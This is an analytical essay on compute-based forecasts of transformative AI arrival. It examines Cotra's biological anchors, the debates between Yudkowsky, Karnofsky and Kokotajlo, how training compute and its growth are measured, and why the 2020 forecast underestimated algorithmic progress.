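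Computer chess offers some evidence on whether more compute can make up for old methods. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay reported that modern software would have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of what the winner, Fritz, spent on compute, while modern hardware would have cut that spending by far more than a factor of a thousand. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard of play, but software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard, because no practical amount of compute brings the old programs up to it.

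So even when hardware explains most of the progress up to a given year, reaching a new level of performance with that year's methods may take an astronomical amount of compute. A forecaster can reserve some probability for this possibility instead of abandoning the forecast. In the running example, a 30% chance that no amount of compute in the range would be enough lowers the chance of arrival within nine years from 75% to about 53%. Cotra does the same by assigning 10% to requirements above all her anchors. The forecast becomes worthless only if the reserved probability is close to 100%, or if the probabilities inside the range are no better than guesses.

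### Does more uncertainty mean a later date?

Near the end of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali argues that when the requirement is so uncertain, it is cautious to expect transformative AI later. Yudkowsky's own expectations imply a median well before 2050, while Cotra's median is around 2050 and her distribution has more entropy, meaning that its probabilities are more spread out. Humbali concludes that, to the extent Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards the distribution with more entropy, which means a later median.

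Yudkowsky answers with a more extreme case. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away has even more entropy, but few people would call it modest, because it implies something like 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

Greater uncertainty also brings the forecast date closer in the running example, which uses less extreme numbers. A forecaster who is sure that the requirement lies between 10^33 and 10^37 FLOP puts the median arrival ten years away. If she becomes less sure and extends the range down to 10^25 FLOP, the median falls to six years, and the chance of arrival within three years rises from zero to 25%.

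Humbali's inference holds only when the new uncertainty mostly adds higher requirements. If the forecaster's range starts at the present level, extending its top from 10^37 to 10^43 FLOP moves the median from six years to nine. She can't balance this by extending the bottom, because developers have already passed the lower values. Widening the range therefore gives her later dates, but she needs a reason to think the higher requirements are possible.

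Assuming the requirement is "as uncertain as possible" doesn't give a single forecast, because the result depends on the scale used. Spreading the probability evenly over the exponent, from 10^25 to 10^37 FLOP, gives a median of six years. Spreading it evenly over the number of FLOP, within the same limits, puts half the probability above 5 × 10^36 FLOP and gives a median of 11.7 years.

Several commenters on the essay added that a good forecast already allows for the chance of being wrong, so a reminder that it might be wrong isn't new evidence. If a forecaster finds a mistake in one step of her reasoning, she should move back towards the date she would have forecast without that step, which could be earlier or later.

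*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* can cause the same confusion because it concludes that a corrected forecast would be both more uncertain and later. The forecast is later because of an assumption that hardware prices will fall more slowly than Cotra expected. One reader replied that the added uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones, and thought it should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030.

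Yudkowsky needs a separate argument for his view that Cotra's dates are too late. He argues that knowledge seldom goes backwards, so researchers will find methods that need less compute than the ones she could see in 2020. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy objects that he can't call her estimate both meaningless and predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes that this is partly fair and separates the two claims. He says the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and he bases his view that her dates are too late on his own model of AI progress.

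## What limits on timing a wide distribution still supports

A forecaster who can't name the year transformative AI will arrive may still have good reason to think some dates too early or too late to be likely. Karnofsky defended Cotra's method on these grounds in 2021, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method could still bound the date by showing which probabilities are hard to defend, even though it couldn't pinpoint the most likely year.

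Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which, as he understands them, estimate every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and combine them into a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. It also proceeds as if developers will train one huge model by brute-force trial and error, which Karnofsky doubts. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and attract money and data. They would then take on broader work until some combination of them automates enough of science and technology, without any single decisive training run.

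### Karnofsky's probabilities

The table sets his figures beside Cotra's headline forecast, as *Biological Anchors* reports it.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible | Cotra's nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | 10% by 2031 |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% | 50% by 2052 |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% | Almost 80% by 2100 |

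His figure for 2060 starts from Cotra's projections that by then someone could afford about the largest training runs one could imagine needing, with models ten times the size of a human brain and tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. He calls this "swimming in compute". Researchers would also have had forty years to improve algorithms, collect data and work on other obstacles, roughly the time between the Apple IIe and his essay.

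From this he concludes that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics, if he would be mildly surprised by something not happening, he gives it a 60–65% chance. He thinks a claim this large carries a burden of proof, so he lowers the figure to 50%.

He would be significantly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2100, because the projections make even the evolution anchor affordable by then, and eighty years is longer than programmable computers had existed when he wrote. He found the optimistic scenarios for 2036 plausible, partly because profitable AI products could attract investment that speeds up further progress. But each scenario needed several uncertain things to go right. If long-horizon training were necessary, there would hardly be enough compute by 2036, and fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data.

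Getting from affordable compute to a probability therefore requires judgement, and nothing in the method explains why the range for 2060 should stop at 25% rather than 15%. The ranges still exclude some common opinions. Someone who gives transformative AI a 5% chance this century has to explain what would delay it for decades after compute stopped being scarce. Karnofsky wanted the forecast mainly to decide how seriously to take the possibility that this century will be the most important in history.

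### A ceiling in the running example

The limit on early dates is easier to derive. If the requirement distribution covers every route to transformative AI, then nobody can build it before effective compute reaches the requirement, so:

P(arrival by a date) ≤ P(requirement ≤ highest effective compute reachable by that date)

In the running example, the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10^25 and 10^37 FLOP, and effective compute is now 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a forecaster is sure that limits on money, chips and ideas will keep effective compute from rising by more than 6 orders of magnitude before some date. Half of the distribution lies at or below the resulting maximum of 10^31 FLOP, so the probability of arrival by that date is at most 50%. Missing data or slow deployment could only lower that probability.

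This ceiling still holds when the distribution is wide. If the forecaster extends the top of her range from 10^37 to 10^43 FLOP, the same 6 OOMs cover a third of it and the ceiling drops to 33%. To set the ceiling, she needs to know only the share of the distribution at or below 10^31 FLOP, and can be completely unsure how the rest is spread.

The ceiling does depend on some assumptions:

- **The distribution includes the cheapest route.** Karnofsky concedes that a breakthrough, perhaps one inspired by neuroscience, could avoid the massive trial and error that Cotra costed. If the forecaster sees a 20% chance of such a route before the date, the ceiling rises from 50% to 60%.
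- **The cap on growth holds.** It has to cover better algorithms as well as more hardware. If there is a 20% chance that effective compute rises by 9 OOMs instead of 6, the ceiling becomes 55%.
- **The share below 10^31 FLOP is a reasonable estimate.** A critic who thinks the whole distribution is invented has no reason to accept a ceiling based on it.

Compute data matter mainly for estimating the cap. If current effective compute were twice the estimate, the ceiling would rise by about one percentage point, after excluding the compute requirements that the higher figure rules out. If the cap were 7 OOMs instead of 6, the ceiling would rise by eight points.

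Caps are also easy to get wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a comparison in which effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold implied by Cotra's assumptions. At the slower rate, growing by 6 OOMs takes nearly eleven years, so a forecaster would have applied the 50% cap to dates that far off. At the faster rate, it takes less than six. Alexander says most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Forecasters at the early end of that range put the probability by 2036 above 50%, a view Karnofsky found hard to understand in 2021.

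A lower bound on the probability of transformative AI by a given date needs stronger assumptions than an upper bound. In the example, once effective compute has risen by 9 OOMs, there is a 75% chance that it is enough, but that becomes a 75% chance of arrival only if compute is the only obstacle. Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 are claims of this kind, which is why he relies so heavily on the decades available for solving other problems. Cotra expected her model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, when data or testing could hold developers back, and too low for dates like 2075, by which time someone would probably have found another way to build transformative AI.

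### Could progress stop however much compute developers add?

In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks how a calculation can be uninformative about a quantity if it gives at least a soft upper limit on it. Yudkowsky answers that the limit assumes the architecture can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thinks is probably false. He suspected that a brain-sized GPT model would level off near GPT-4, which didn't exist yet. If he was right, adding more compute would bring almost no improvement, so no amount would guarantee human-level intelligence.

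Karnofsky replied that he didn't expect the exact GPT architecture to be enough either. He thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, and that researchers would have decades to improve on it while compute grew. Yudkowsky had called the assumption tentative and probably false, and Karnofsky called a slightly modified version of it "tentative and probably true". The evidence available in 2021 wasn't enough to determine which of them was right.

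The ceiling holds despite a possible plateau. If the forecaster in the running example sees a 30% chance that no amount of compute is enough, her ceiling falls from 50% to 35%, so "at most 50%" is still true. But the ceiling could be too low if researchers find a method that needs less compute, as Yudkowsky also expects.

AI systems have since gone well beyond GPT-4 and now complete some tasks that take people hours. Alexander concludes that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, have mostly held. He also concludes that the paradigm shift he took Yudkowsky to be predicting hasn't happened. But he notes a change around 2024, when developers began to get better results by having models do more computation while answering a question. Cotra's model doesn't include this "test-time compute".

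*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) treats that change as the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. Its author estimates that GPT-5 used at most about one order of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about two orders of magnitude more than the last. If progress sped up anyway, much of the improvement must have come from sources other than larger training runs.

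A commenter on that post disagreed, arguing that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter also argued that the reinforcement learning developers now add, which rewards a model for good results, is far less efficient than ordinary training on text. Developers could increase reinforcement learning quickly at first because they had used very little of it on language models before. The commenter saw these as one-off gains, small beside the many orders of magnitude that ordinary training has already contributed.

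Yudkowsky's guess is hard to judge because it was about scaling the GPT architecture to the size of a brain with 2021 training methods, and developers changed their methods long before their models got that large. But Karnofsky needed only the weaker claim that something close to GPT would keep improving, and so far it has. Anyone who took Yudkowsky's guess to mean that deep learning would stall near GPT-4 was wrong. Progress so far doesn't rule out a later plateau. The new methods also show how a cap based only on training compute can be too low.

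### What twelve more orders of magnitude would buy

Karnofsky pointed readers to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* for more on the "swimming in compute" intuition. Kokotajlo asked how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, and described five things developers could have built by the end of 2020.

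| Project | What developers would do | Where the compute would go |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Enlarge the StarCraft system AlphaStar to the size of a human brain and train it on 30,000 video games | About 10^34 FLOP on the games, the rest on predicting text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a model with 10^17 parameters on text, audio and video, then have many calls to it share out the parts of a task | Over 10^34 FLOP on training, the rest on selecting the arrangements that work best |
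| Crystal Nights | Rerun evolution in a virtual world and breed for intelligence | 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution |
| Skunkworks | Search automatically for better engineering designs | More detailed simulations that use a million times more compute, for 1,000 variants over 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | Simulate brains based on a rough scan and keep adjusting the ones that learn | 10^25 FLOP per simulated year, for 100,000 brains over 100,000 generations |

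The plateau objection applies mainly to the projects on the list that depend on language models continuing to improve with scale. In a later comment, Kokotajlo gave perhaps a 20% chance that the scaling laws would level off within six more orders of magnitude. If they did, he thought Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar would probably fail, but the other three projects would be much less affected.

He answered his own question with 90%, and would have said 99% if he had ignored other people's disagreement and the chance that he had missed something. Cotra's median of roughly 10^35 FLOP amounts to an answer of 50%.

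The scenarios are weak evidence for a figure as high as 90%. Kokotajlo admitted that he had described how each system would be trained and left readers to work out what it could do. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, questioned Neuromorph by applying the same method to a worm with 302 neurons. Simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3. Yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had produced anything as capable as a worm this way.

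Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah pointed out that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. Kokotajlo thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to succeed, but still gave it better than even odds. Shah's objection doesn't apply directly to the other four, but it shows that a plausible recipe can be far from a working system.

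Kokotajlo then calculated how Cotra's forecast would change for someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough, rather than the 50% in Cotra's distribution. He moved the extra 30 percentage points from requirements above 10^35 FLOP to those below it, in proportion to the probability the lower requirements already had. This multiplies every probability below 10^35 FLOP by 80/50, or 1.6. The chance of transformative AI by a little after 2040 rises from 30% to 48%, so the median moves from a little after 2050 to about ten years earlier.

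### Where does the probability go?

That calculation assumes the extra probability spreads proportionally over all the lower compute requirements. The reviewers who discussed the post with Kokotajlo in *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* disputed this. One of them argued by analogy that learning 10^12 dollars would be enough to make something shouldn't make anyone more confident that 10^6 dollars would be enough.

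Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose a town is building a bridge, and you guess that it will take between 10^2 and 10^9 tons of steel. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, so the town's bridge almost certainly won't need more. He argued that you should spread the probability you had given to higher figures over the whole remaining range, rather than put it all just below the record, so 100 or 1,000 tons becomes more likely than before.

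This is right if you know nothing else about the bridge. But your low guesses might all have come from the chance that the town is building a footbridge. A record set by a road bridge doesn't make a footbridge any more likely, so in that case the probability should go to ordinary road bridges.

A commenter in the thread made the same objection with two coins. You flip both and score 1 if the first lands heads. If the first lands tails, you score 2 if the second is heads and 3 if it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you see that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible. Spreading its 25% over the other two scores in proportion to their chances would raise the chance of a 1 to 67%. But the coins are independent, so the chance of a 1 stays at 50% and the whole 25% goes to a score of 2.

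Kokotajlo replied that this is ordinary updating, since seeing heads also eliminates the half of the 1s in which the second coin was tails. He is right, but the proportional rule still works only when the new evidence fits all the surviving possibilities equally well, which may not be true for compute requirements. The commenter thought requirements might be less than 4 OOMs away mostly because existing techniques might combine in some unexpectedly powerful way. Learning that straightforward scaling works with 12 more OOMs is little evidence about whether they will.

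In the running example, the forecaster starts with a 50% chance that 6 more OOMs are enough, then raises that to 80%. The rows differ only in where she puts the extra 30 percentage points.

| Where the extra 30 points go | Arrival within 3 years | Arrival within 6 years | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, nothing added | 25% | 50% | 6 years |
| In proportion, from 10^25 to 10^31 FLOP | 40% | 80% | 3.75 years |
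| Only from 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP | 25% | 80% | 4.4 years |
| Only from 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP | 25% | 80% | 5.2 years |

The median moves earlier in every case, but the chance of arrival within three years may not change. Kokotajlo's ten-year shift is therefore near the top of the range that an 80% answer implies, unless there is a separate reason to give more weight to low compute requirements.

Someone who gives 80% to 12 OOMs more compute being enough, but only 20% to 6, has 60% between the two, an average of 10% per OOM, and only 20% for everything above 12. Kokotajlo asked why anyone would be so much more confident that the requirement is 11 OOMs away than that it is 13. His arguments for 12 OOMs were nearly as strong for 11 or 10, so he thought the probability should taper off gradually. He suggested that someone at 80% for 12 OOMs should give at least 50% to 9 and perhaps 25% to 6.

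One reviewer saw nothing wrong with a sharp drop in probability above 12 extra OOMs, arguing that if all five projects failed with that much compute, the problem would have to be fundamentally difficult and a thirteenth OOM would hardly help. That is a reason for the drop above 12, but it doesn't explain why the probability should be concentrated just below 12. The commenter who used the coin example took a position between the two. They expected the chance of a low requirement to rise by less than its proportional share, but were very unsure by how much.

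## How well current compute is known, and why its growth rate matters more

Compute tracking measures the current level of compute and how fast it is growing, and gives early warning of limits that could slow that growth. The level has become harder to measure because several leading developers no longer publish the details of their models.

### Estimating one model's training compute

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, anyone can calculate the number of operations used in training. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, explains why training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Running a token through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. For models that use only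 some of their parameters on each token, the calculation includes only those parameters.

The shortcut is good but not exact. For the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models now follow, Epoch AI calculated the compute layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, which multiplies the model's 213 million parameters by its 7.5 billion training tokens and by 6, gives 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold many parameters but require almost no arithmetic.

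The other method starts from the hardware. OpenAI reported that one version of ImageGPT, a model that generates images, took about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. A V100 can do at most 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. The share of the maximum that they reach is the utilisation, which Epoch AI took to be 30%:

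2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of their chips' peak speed, so the true compute could be up to two thirds higher than an estimate that assumes 30%. Epoch AI also had to guess which number format OpenAI used, which affects the estimate because chips run faster on less precise numbers. For the medical model MedBERT, such missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

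Epoch AI gives each estimate a 90% interval. The table adds the standard deviation each interval implies if the errors are normally distributed on a log scale.

| Label | 90% interval | Standard deviation | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | 0.3 OOM | The developer reports everything, or everything except utilisation |
| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | 0.6 OOM | An important detail is missing, as with MedBERT |
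| Speculative | A factor of 31 either way | 0.9 OOM | Analysts piece together hardware and duration from second-hand reports, as with GPT-4 |

A "confident" estimate is therefore about as good as the factor-of-two estimate in the running example. A speculative one is much worse, but replacing it with the exact figure would only reduce the standard deviation of the arrival date from 3.58 years to 3.46.

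When a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, analysts can estimate its compute from its test scores. They fit a curve of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then find the compute on that curve that matches the model's score. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding known figures and trying to recover them, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest listed error was for DeepSeek-V2, where the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

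The method doesn't suit reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so can score well without more training. Researchers also can't use its results to study how capability depends on compute, because the method assumes that relationship.

### The largest known training runs

In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and its highest estimate was 4.6 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok-3. Eight of the 33 models have no estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI inferred that they belonged on the list from how well they performed and how much hardware their developers had.

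Training compute is even harder to estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. An Epoch AI overview that links to survey data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parts of the overview are out of date, but the listing suggests that Epoch AI had no public figure for a larger run.

According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Suppose that is all we know. The run might have lasted anywhere from one month to six, a factor of six. Utilisation could be between 30% and 50%, a factor of 1.7, and the number format could add a factor of two. Multiplied together, these give a range of about twentyfold, or 1.3 OOMs. That would be a poor measurement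 by the standards of 2020, but in OOMs the range is only a ninth as wide as the range for the compute requirement in the running example.

A newer model may also use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text, and couldn't yet expand it to the scale of GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who tracked only the company's newest flagship model would have seen compute fall while the company's total use grew substantially.

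### An error in the level and an error in growth

The arrival formula divides the gap between current compute and the requirement by the growth rate of compute. Misjudging current compute therefore shifts every projected arrival date by the same amount, but an error in the growth rate changes the time remaining proportionally, so it matters more the further away the requirement is.

The table shows both in the running example, with the same requirement distribution in every row.

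| | 25% chance of arrival within | Median arrival | 75% chance of arrival within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example: 1 OOM a year | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| Current compute is half the estimate | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 9.3 years |
| Growth of 0.7 OOM a year | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 12.9 years |
| Growth of 0.5 OOM a year | 6 years | 12 years | 18 years |

A factor-of-two error in estimated current compute is 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM), which takes 0.3 years to make up at a growth rate of 1 OOM a year. Halving the growth rate delays the median date by six years, which is twenty times as long.

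When the compute gap is larger, the growth rate can move the forecast from this decade to the end of the century. Closing the ten-OOM gap in Alexander's example takes about 10 years at 10.7x a year, the growth rate he cites for the years since 2020, but about 68 years at 1.4x a year. The slower rate is roughly what a developer would get from cheaper chips alone, with a fixed budget and no better algorithms.

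Growth is also easier to measure than the level in one respect. If analysts underestimate every model's compute by a factor of two, the growth rate is still correct. Errors that differ between models matter less over a long period. If the estimates at the two ends of a six-year period are each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the measured growth is off by a factor of nine in total, or 0.16 OOM a year.

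Over a single year, though, the same two errors would amount to 0.95 OOM, enough to hide a complete halt in growth or to make it look as if growth had halted when it hadn't. Secrecy about recent models does the most damage to these short-term estimates of growth. If the figure for a 2026 model is uncertain, the resulting error in the level of compute hardly affects the forecast, but the uncertainty could keep a forecaster from noticing for a year or two that growth has slowed.

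### How fast physical compute is growing

Data on chip sales and data centres help fill that gap. The next table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated in November 2026) and its June 2026 analysis of data centres.

| Quantity | Growth per year | In OOMs | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 0.70 | 2020 |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3x | 0.52 | August 2024 |
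| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 0.40 | 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 0.17 | 2023 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth in training compute is 4x to 6x. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to May 2024, found growth of up to 9x a year among notable language models, which started out small compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds. After the largest language models caught up with those systems, around mid-2020, growth at the frontier was about 5x a year. Extrapolating 9x instead of 5x for ten years would add 2.5 orders of magnitude to the compute forecast.

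Epoch AI mostly infers a data centre's computing capacity from its power supply, which it estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expects its figures for the record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, which is more accurate than its estimates for most closed models. But there are few record-holders, so the growth trend fitted to them is uncertain. When Epoch added random errors of a realistic size to the data and refitted the trend, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

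Training runs can't grow at 5x indefinitely while the supply of new chips grows at 2.5x, because developers have to make up the difference by running chips for longer or taking a larger share of them.

### What could slow it down

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but that trend can't continue for long. A run that lasts too long finishes with old chips and old methods, so at some point a developer does better to start later with newer ones. Epoch AI thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate by using more chips at once.

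There is also a limit to how much developers can gain by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of its research, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even if they took all of it, their compute would rise only three- to fivefold, which is about one year's growth at the current rate. They could also devote more of their compute to a single training run, leaving less for experiments and paying customers. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to come much closer to this limit within a few years. It says that speeding up chip production to compensate would take dramatic changes in the economy, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

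Funding could be the first limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can still borrow or sell shares, but growth then depends on how much investors will finance.

Nobody knows when growth in spending on training runs will stop. In its 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI assumed with 80% confidence that the most anyone would spend on one run was between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. If a run costs $1 billion today and costs keep growing at the current 3.5x a year, spending would reach the lower limit in just over two years and the upper one in about six. A hundredfold uncertainty about the limit therefore shifts the slowdown by less than four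 years. Once spending reaches the limit, it can grow only with the world economy, and most further growth in physical compute has to come from cheaper chips.

Data centres that draw a gigawatt of power, roughly enough for a million American homes, take about two years to build, so most of the sites that could be the largest in 2028 are already visible. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis until the second half of 2027. By November it estimated Colossus 2's capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

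Such a pause doesn't necessarily mean smaller training runs. Developers can divide one site among several jobs, or connect several sites for one job, though this is still uncommon. A forecaster can use the plans to set a rough cap on compute for the next year or two, but can infer little from them about the 2030s.

Epoch AI says on its trends dashboard that compute growth is set to continue through 2030, but its work on training duration and chip supply suggests growth may slow a few years earlier. The difference matters a lot to a forecaster whose median falls around 2030.

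### Why a slowdown lowers the hazard rate

The hazard rate is the probability that transformative AI arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. In a compute-based forecast it depends on how many possible requirements effective compute will pass during that year:

hazard rate = P(requirement is among those passed next year) / P(requirement has not been passed yet)

In the running example, the next year covers one OOM out of the twelve that remain, so the hazard rate is 1/12, or 8.3%. If three years pass without transformative AI arriving, nine OOMs remain and the rate rises to 1/9, or 11.1%.

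Suppose that 0.7 OOM of the yearly growth comes from physical compute and 0.3 from better algorithms, and that physical compute grows more slowly after those three years. If training runs can then grow only as fast as the supply of chips, physical growth falls to 0.4 OOM a year and total growth to 0.7. The hazard rate for the following year is 0.7/9, or 7.8%. If budgets stop growing and only chip prices improve, total growth is 0.47 OOM a year and the hazard rate is 5.2%.

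These cases add no information about the compute requirement, so the distribution over the remaining nine OOMs stays the same. But effective compute grows through fewer of them each year, which moves the median arrival from 6 years from now to 7.3 in the milder case and 9.4 in the more severe one. As long as growth doesn't stop, arrival is later but no less likely in the long run.

A forecaster who looked only at the level could miss this, because training runs would still be setting records every year.

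### The poorly measured part: better algorithms

Physical compute is only part of effective compute. The gain from better algorithms is much harder to measure because researchers can't count it from chips or parameters. They have to choose a task, compare how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same performance on it, and often estimate how an old method would have performed at a scale nobody tried.

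Epoch AI's 2023 model relied on data from image recognition, where efficiency had improved by about 0.4 OOM a year, or 2.5x, with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78 OOM. Epoch AI then adjusted this rate using a staff poll on how well progress in image recognition carries over to transformative AI. Barnett's framework for Epoch AI gives a reason to expect a lower rate for AI in general. Some improvements help only with the task being measured, so measuring one narrow task overstates progress across all tasks.

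Later estimates are higher and no more certain. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the gain at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no gain) to 50x. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated 16x to 60x a year for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match something an earlier model could do.

Catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable and often knows how others achieved it. It can also train its model on the output of a stronger one, and the developer's own compute total doesn't include the compute that went into the stronger model.

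Suppose a leading developer reaches some level of ability with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a rival matches it with 3 × 10^24, about thirty times less. An ability nobody has reached, which would have taken 10^28 FLOP with last year's methods, might still take nearly that much. The date of transformative AI depends on how fast the compute needed for new abilities falls, because the first developer to build it will, by definition, have no earlier example to learn from. How fast the compute needed to match existing abilities falls is more useful for predicting how soon others could follow.

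The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Barnett notes that some methods work well only at a large scale, so comparisons between small models can miss gains that matter at the frontier.

A mistake about a steady growth rate compounds each year. The table shows how far apart the low and high ends of each range would be after one, three and six years. The ranges have different confidence levels, so the comparison is rough.

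| Estimate of yearly growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute, 4x to 6x | 0.2 OOM | 0.5 OOM | 1.1 OOMs |
| Algorithms, image recognition, 0.24 to 0.78 OOM | 0.5 OOM | 1.6 OOMs | 3.2 OOMs |
| Algorithms, catch-up progress, 16x to 60x | 0.6 OOM | 1.7 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs |
| Algorithms, Epoch AI in December 2025, 1x to 50x | 1.7 OOMs | 5.1 OOMs | 10.2 OOMs |

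The widest range for algorithmic progress, 1x to 50x a year, compounds over six years to a spread about as wide as the central 90% of the requirement in the running example, which is 10.8 OOMs. After a little over seven years, it is as wide as the full 12 OOMs. So the premise that effective compute is known far better than the requirement holds today, but it fails for projections of several years if the true rate could really be anywhere in that range.

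The table shows the worst case, in which the rate is constant and our estimate of it is wrong in the same direction every year. If progress varied randomly from year to year around a known average, fast and slow years would partly cancel. The uncertainty would grow with the square root of time, and the widest range would reach only about 4 OOMs after six years. The actual uncertainty is probably a mixture of the two, since researchers disagree about the average.

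In the running example, with physical compute growing 5x, the median arrival under Epoch AI's figures for algorithms is 8.6 years away with no algorithmic gain, 4.1 years away with 6x, and 2.5 years away with 50x. Varying physical growth between 4x and 6x while algorithms improve by 6x moves the median only between 4.3 and 3.9 years. Measuring algorithmic progress better would therefore improve the forecast far more than counting chips better.

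Tracking physical compute may still help us understand algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Barnett tentatively holds this view. He points out that in several fields, including chess programs, algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as hardware has, which would be a strange coincidence if the two were unrelated. Better hardware could explain the similarity by letting people run more experiments or by making demanding methods practical.

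If he is right, a slowdown in physical compute would delay transformative AI by more than the loss of hardware growth alone would. Suppose physical growth in the running example halves from 0.7 to 0.35 OOM a year. If algorithms keep improving by 0.3 OOM a year, the median arrival moves from 6 years away to 9.2. If algorithmic progress also halves, the median moves to 12 years.

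## What went wrong in the 2020 biological anchors forecast

Cotra's 2020 report estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031. Six years later, Alexander treats about 2030 as a typical forecast, and in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he looks for the input responsible for the discrepancy. He relies on John Crox, who in 2025 checked a successor to Cotra's model against measured growth.

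Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's 2020 forecast in 2023. It adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson estimated the compute requirement by the same method as Cotra, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), so most of Crox's findings also apply to Cotra's report.

### Growth as assumed and as measured

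Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and the price of compute. Physical compute grew somewhat faster than they expected because they did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was about algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI's data, the improvement was 200% a year.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
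|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8x (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

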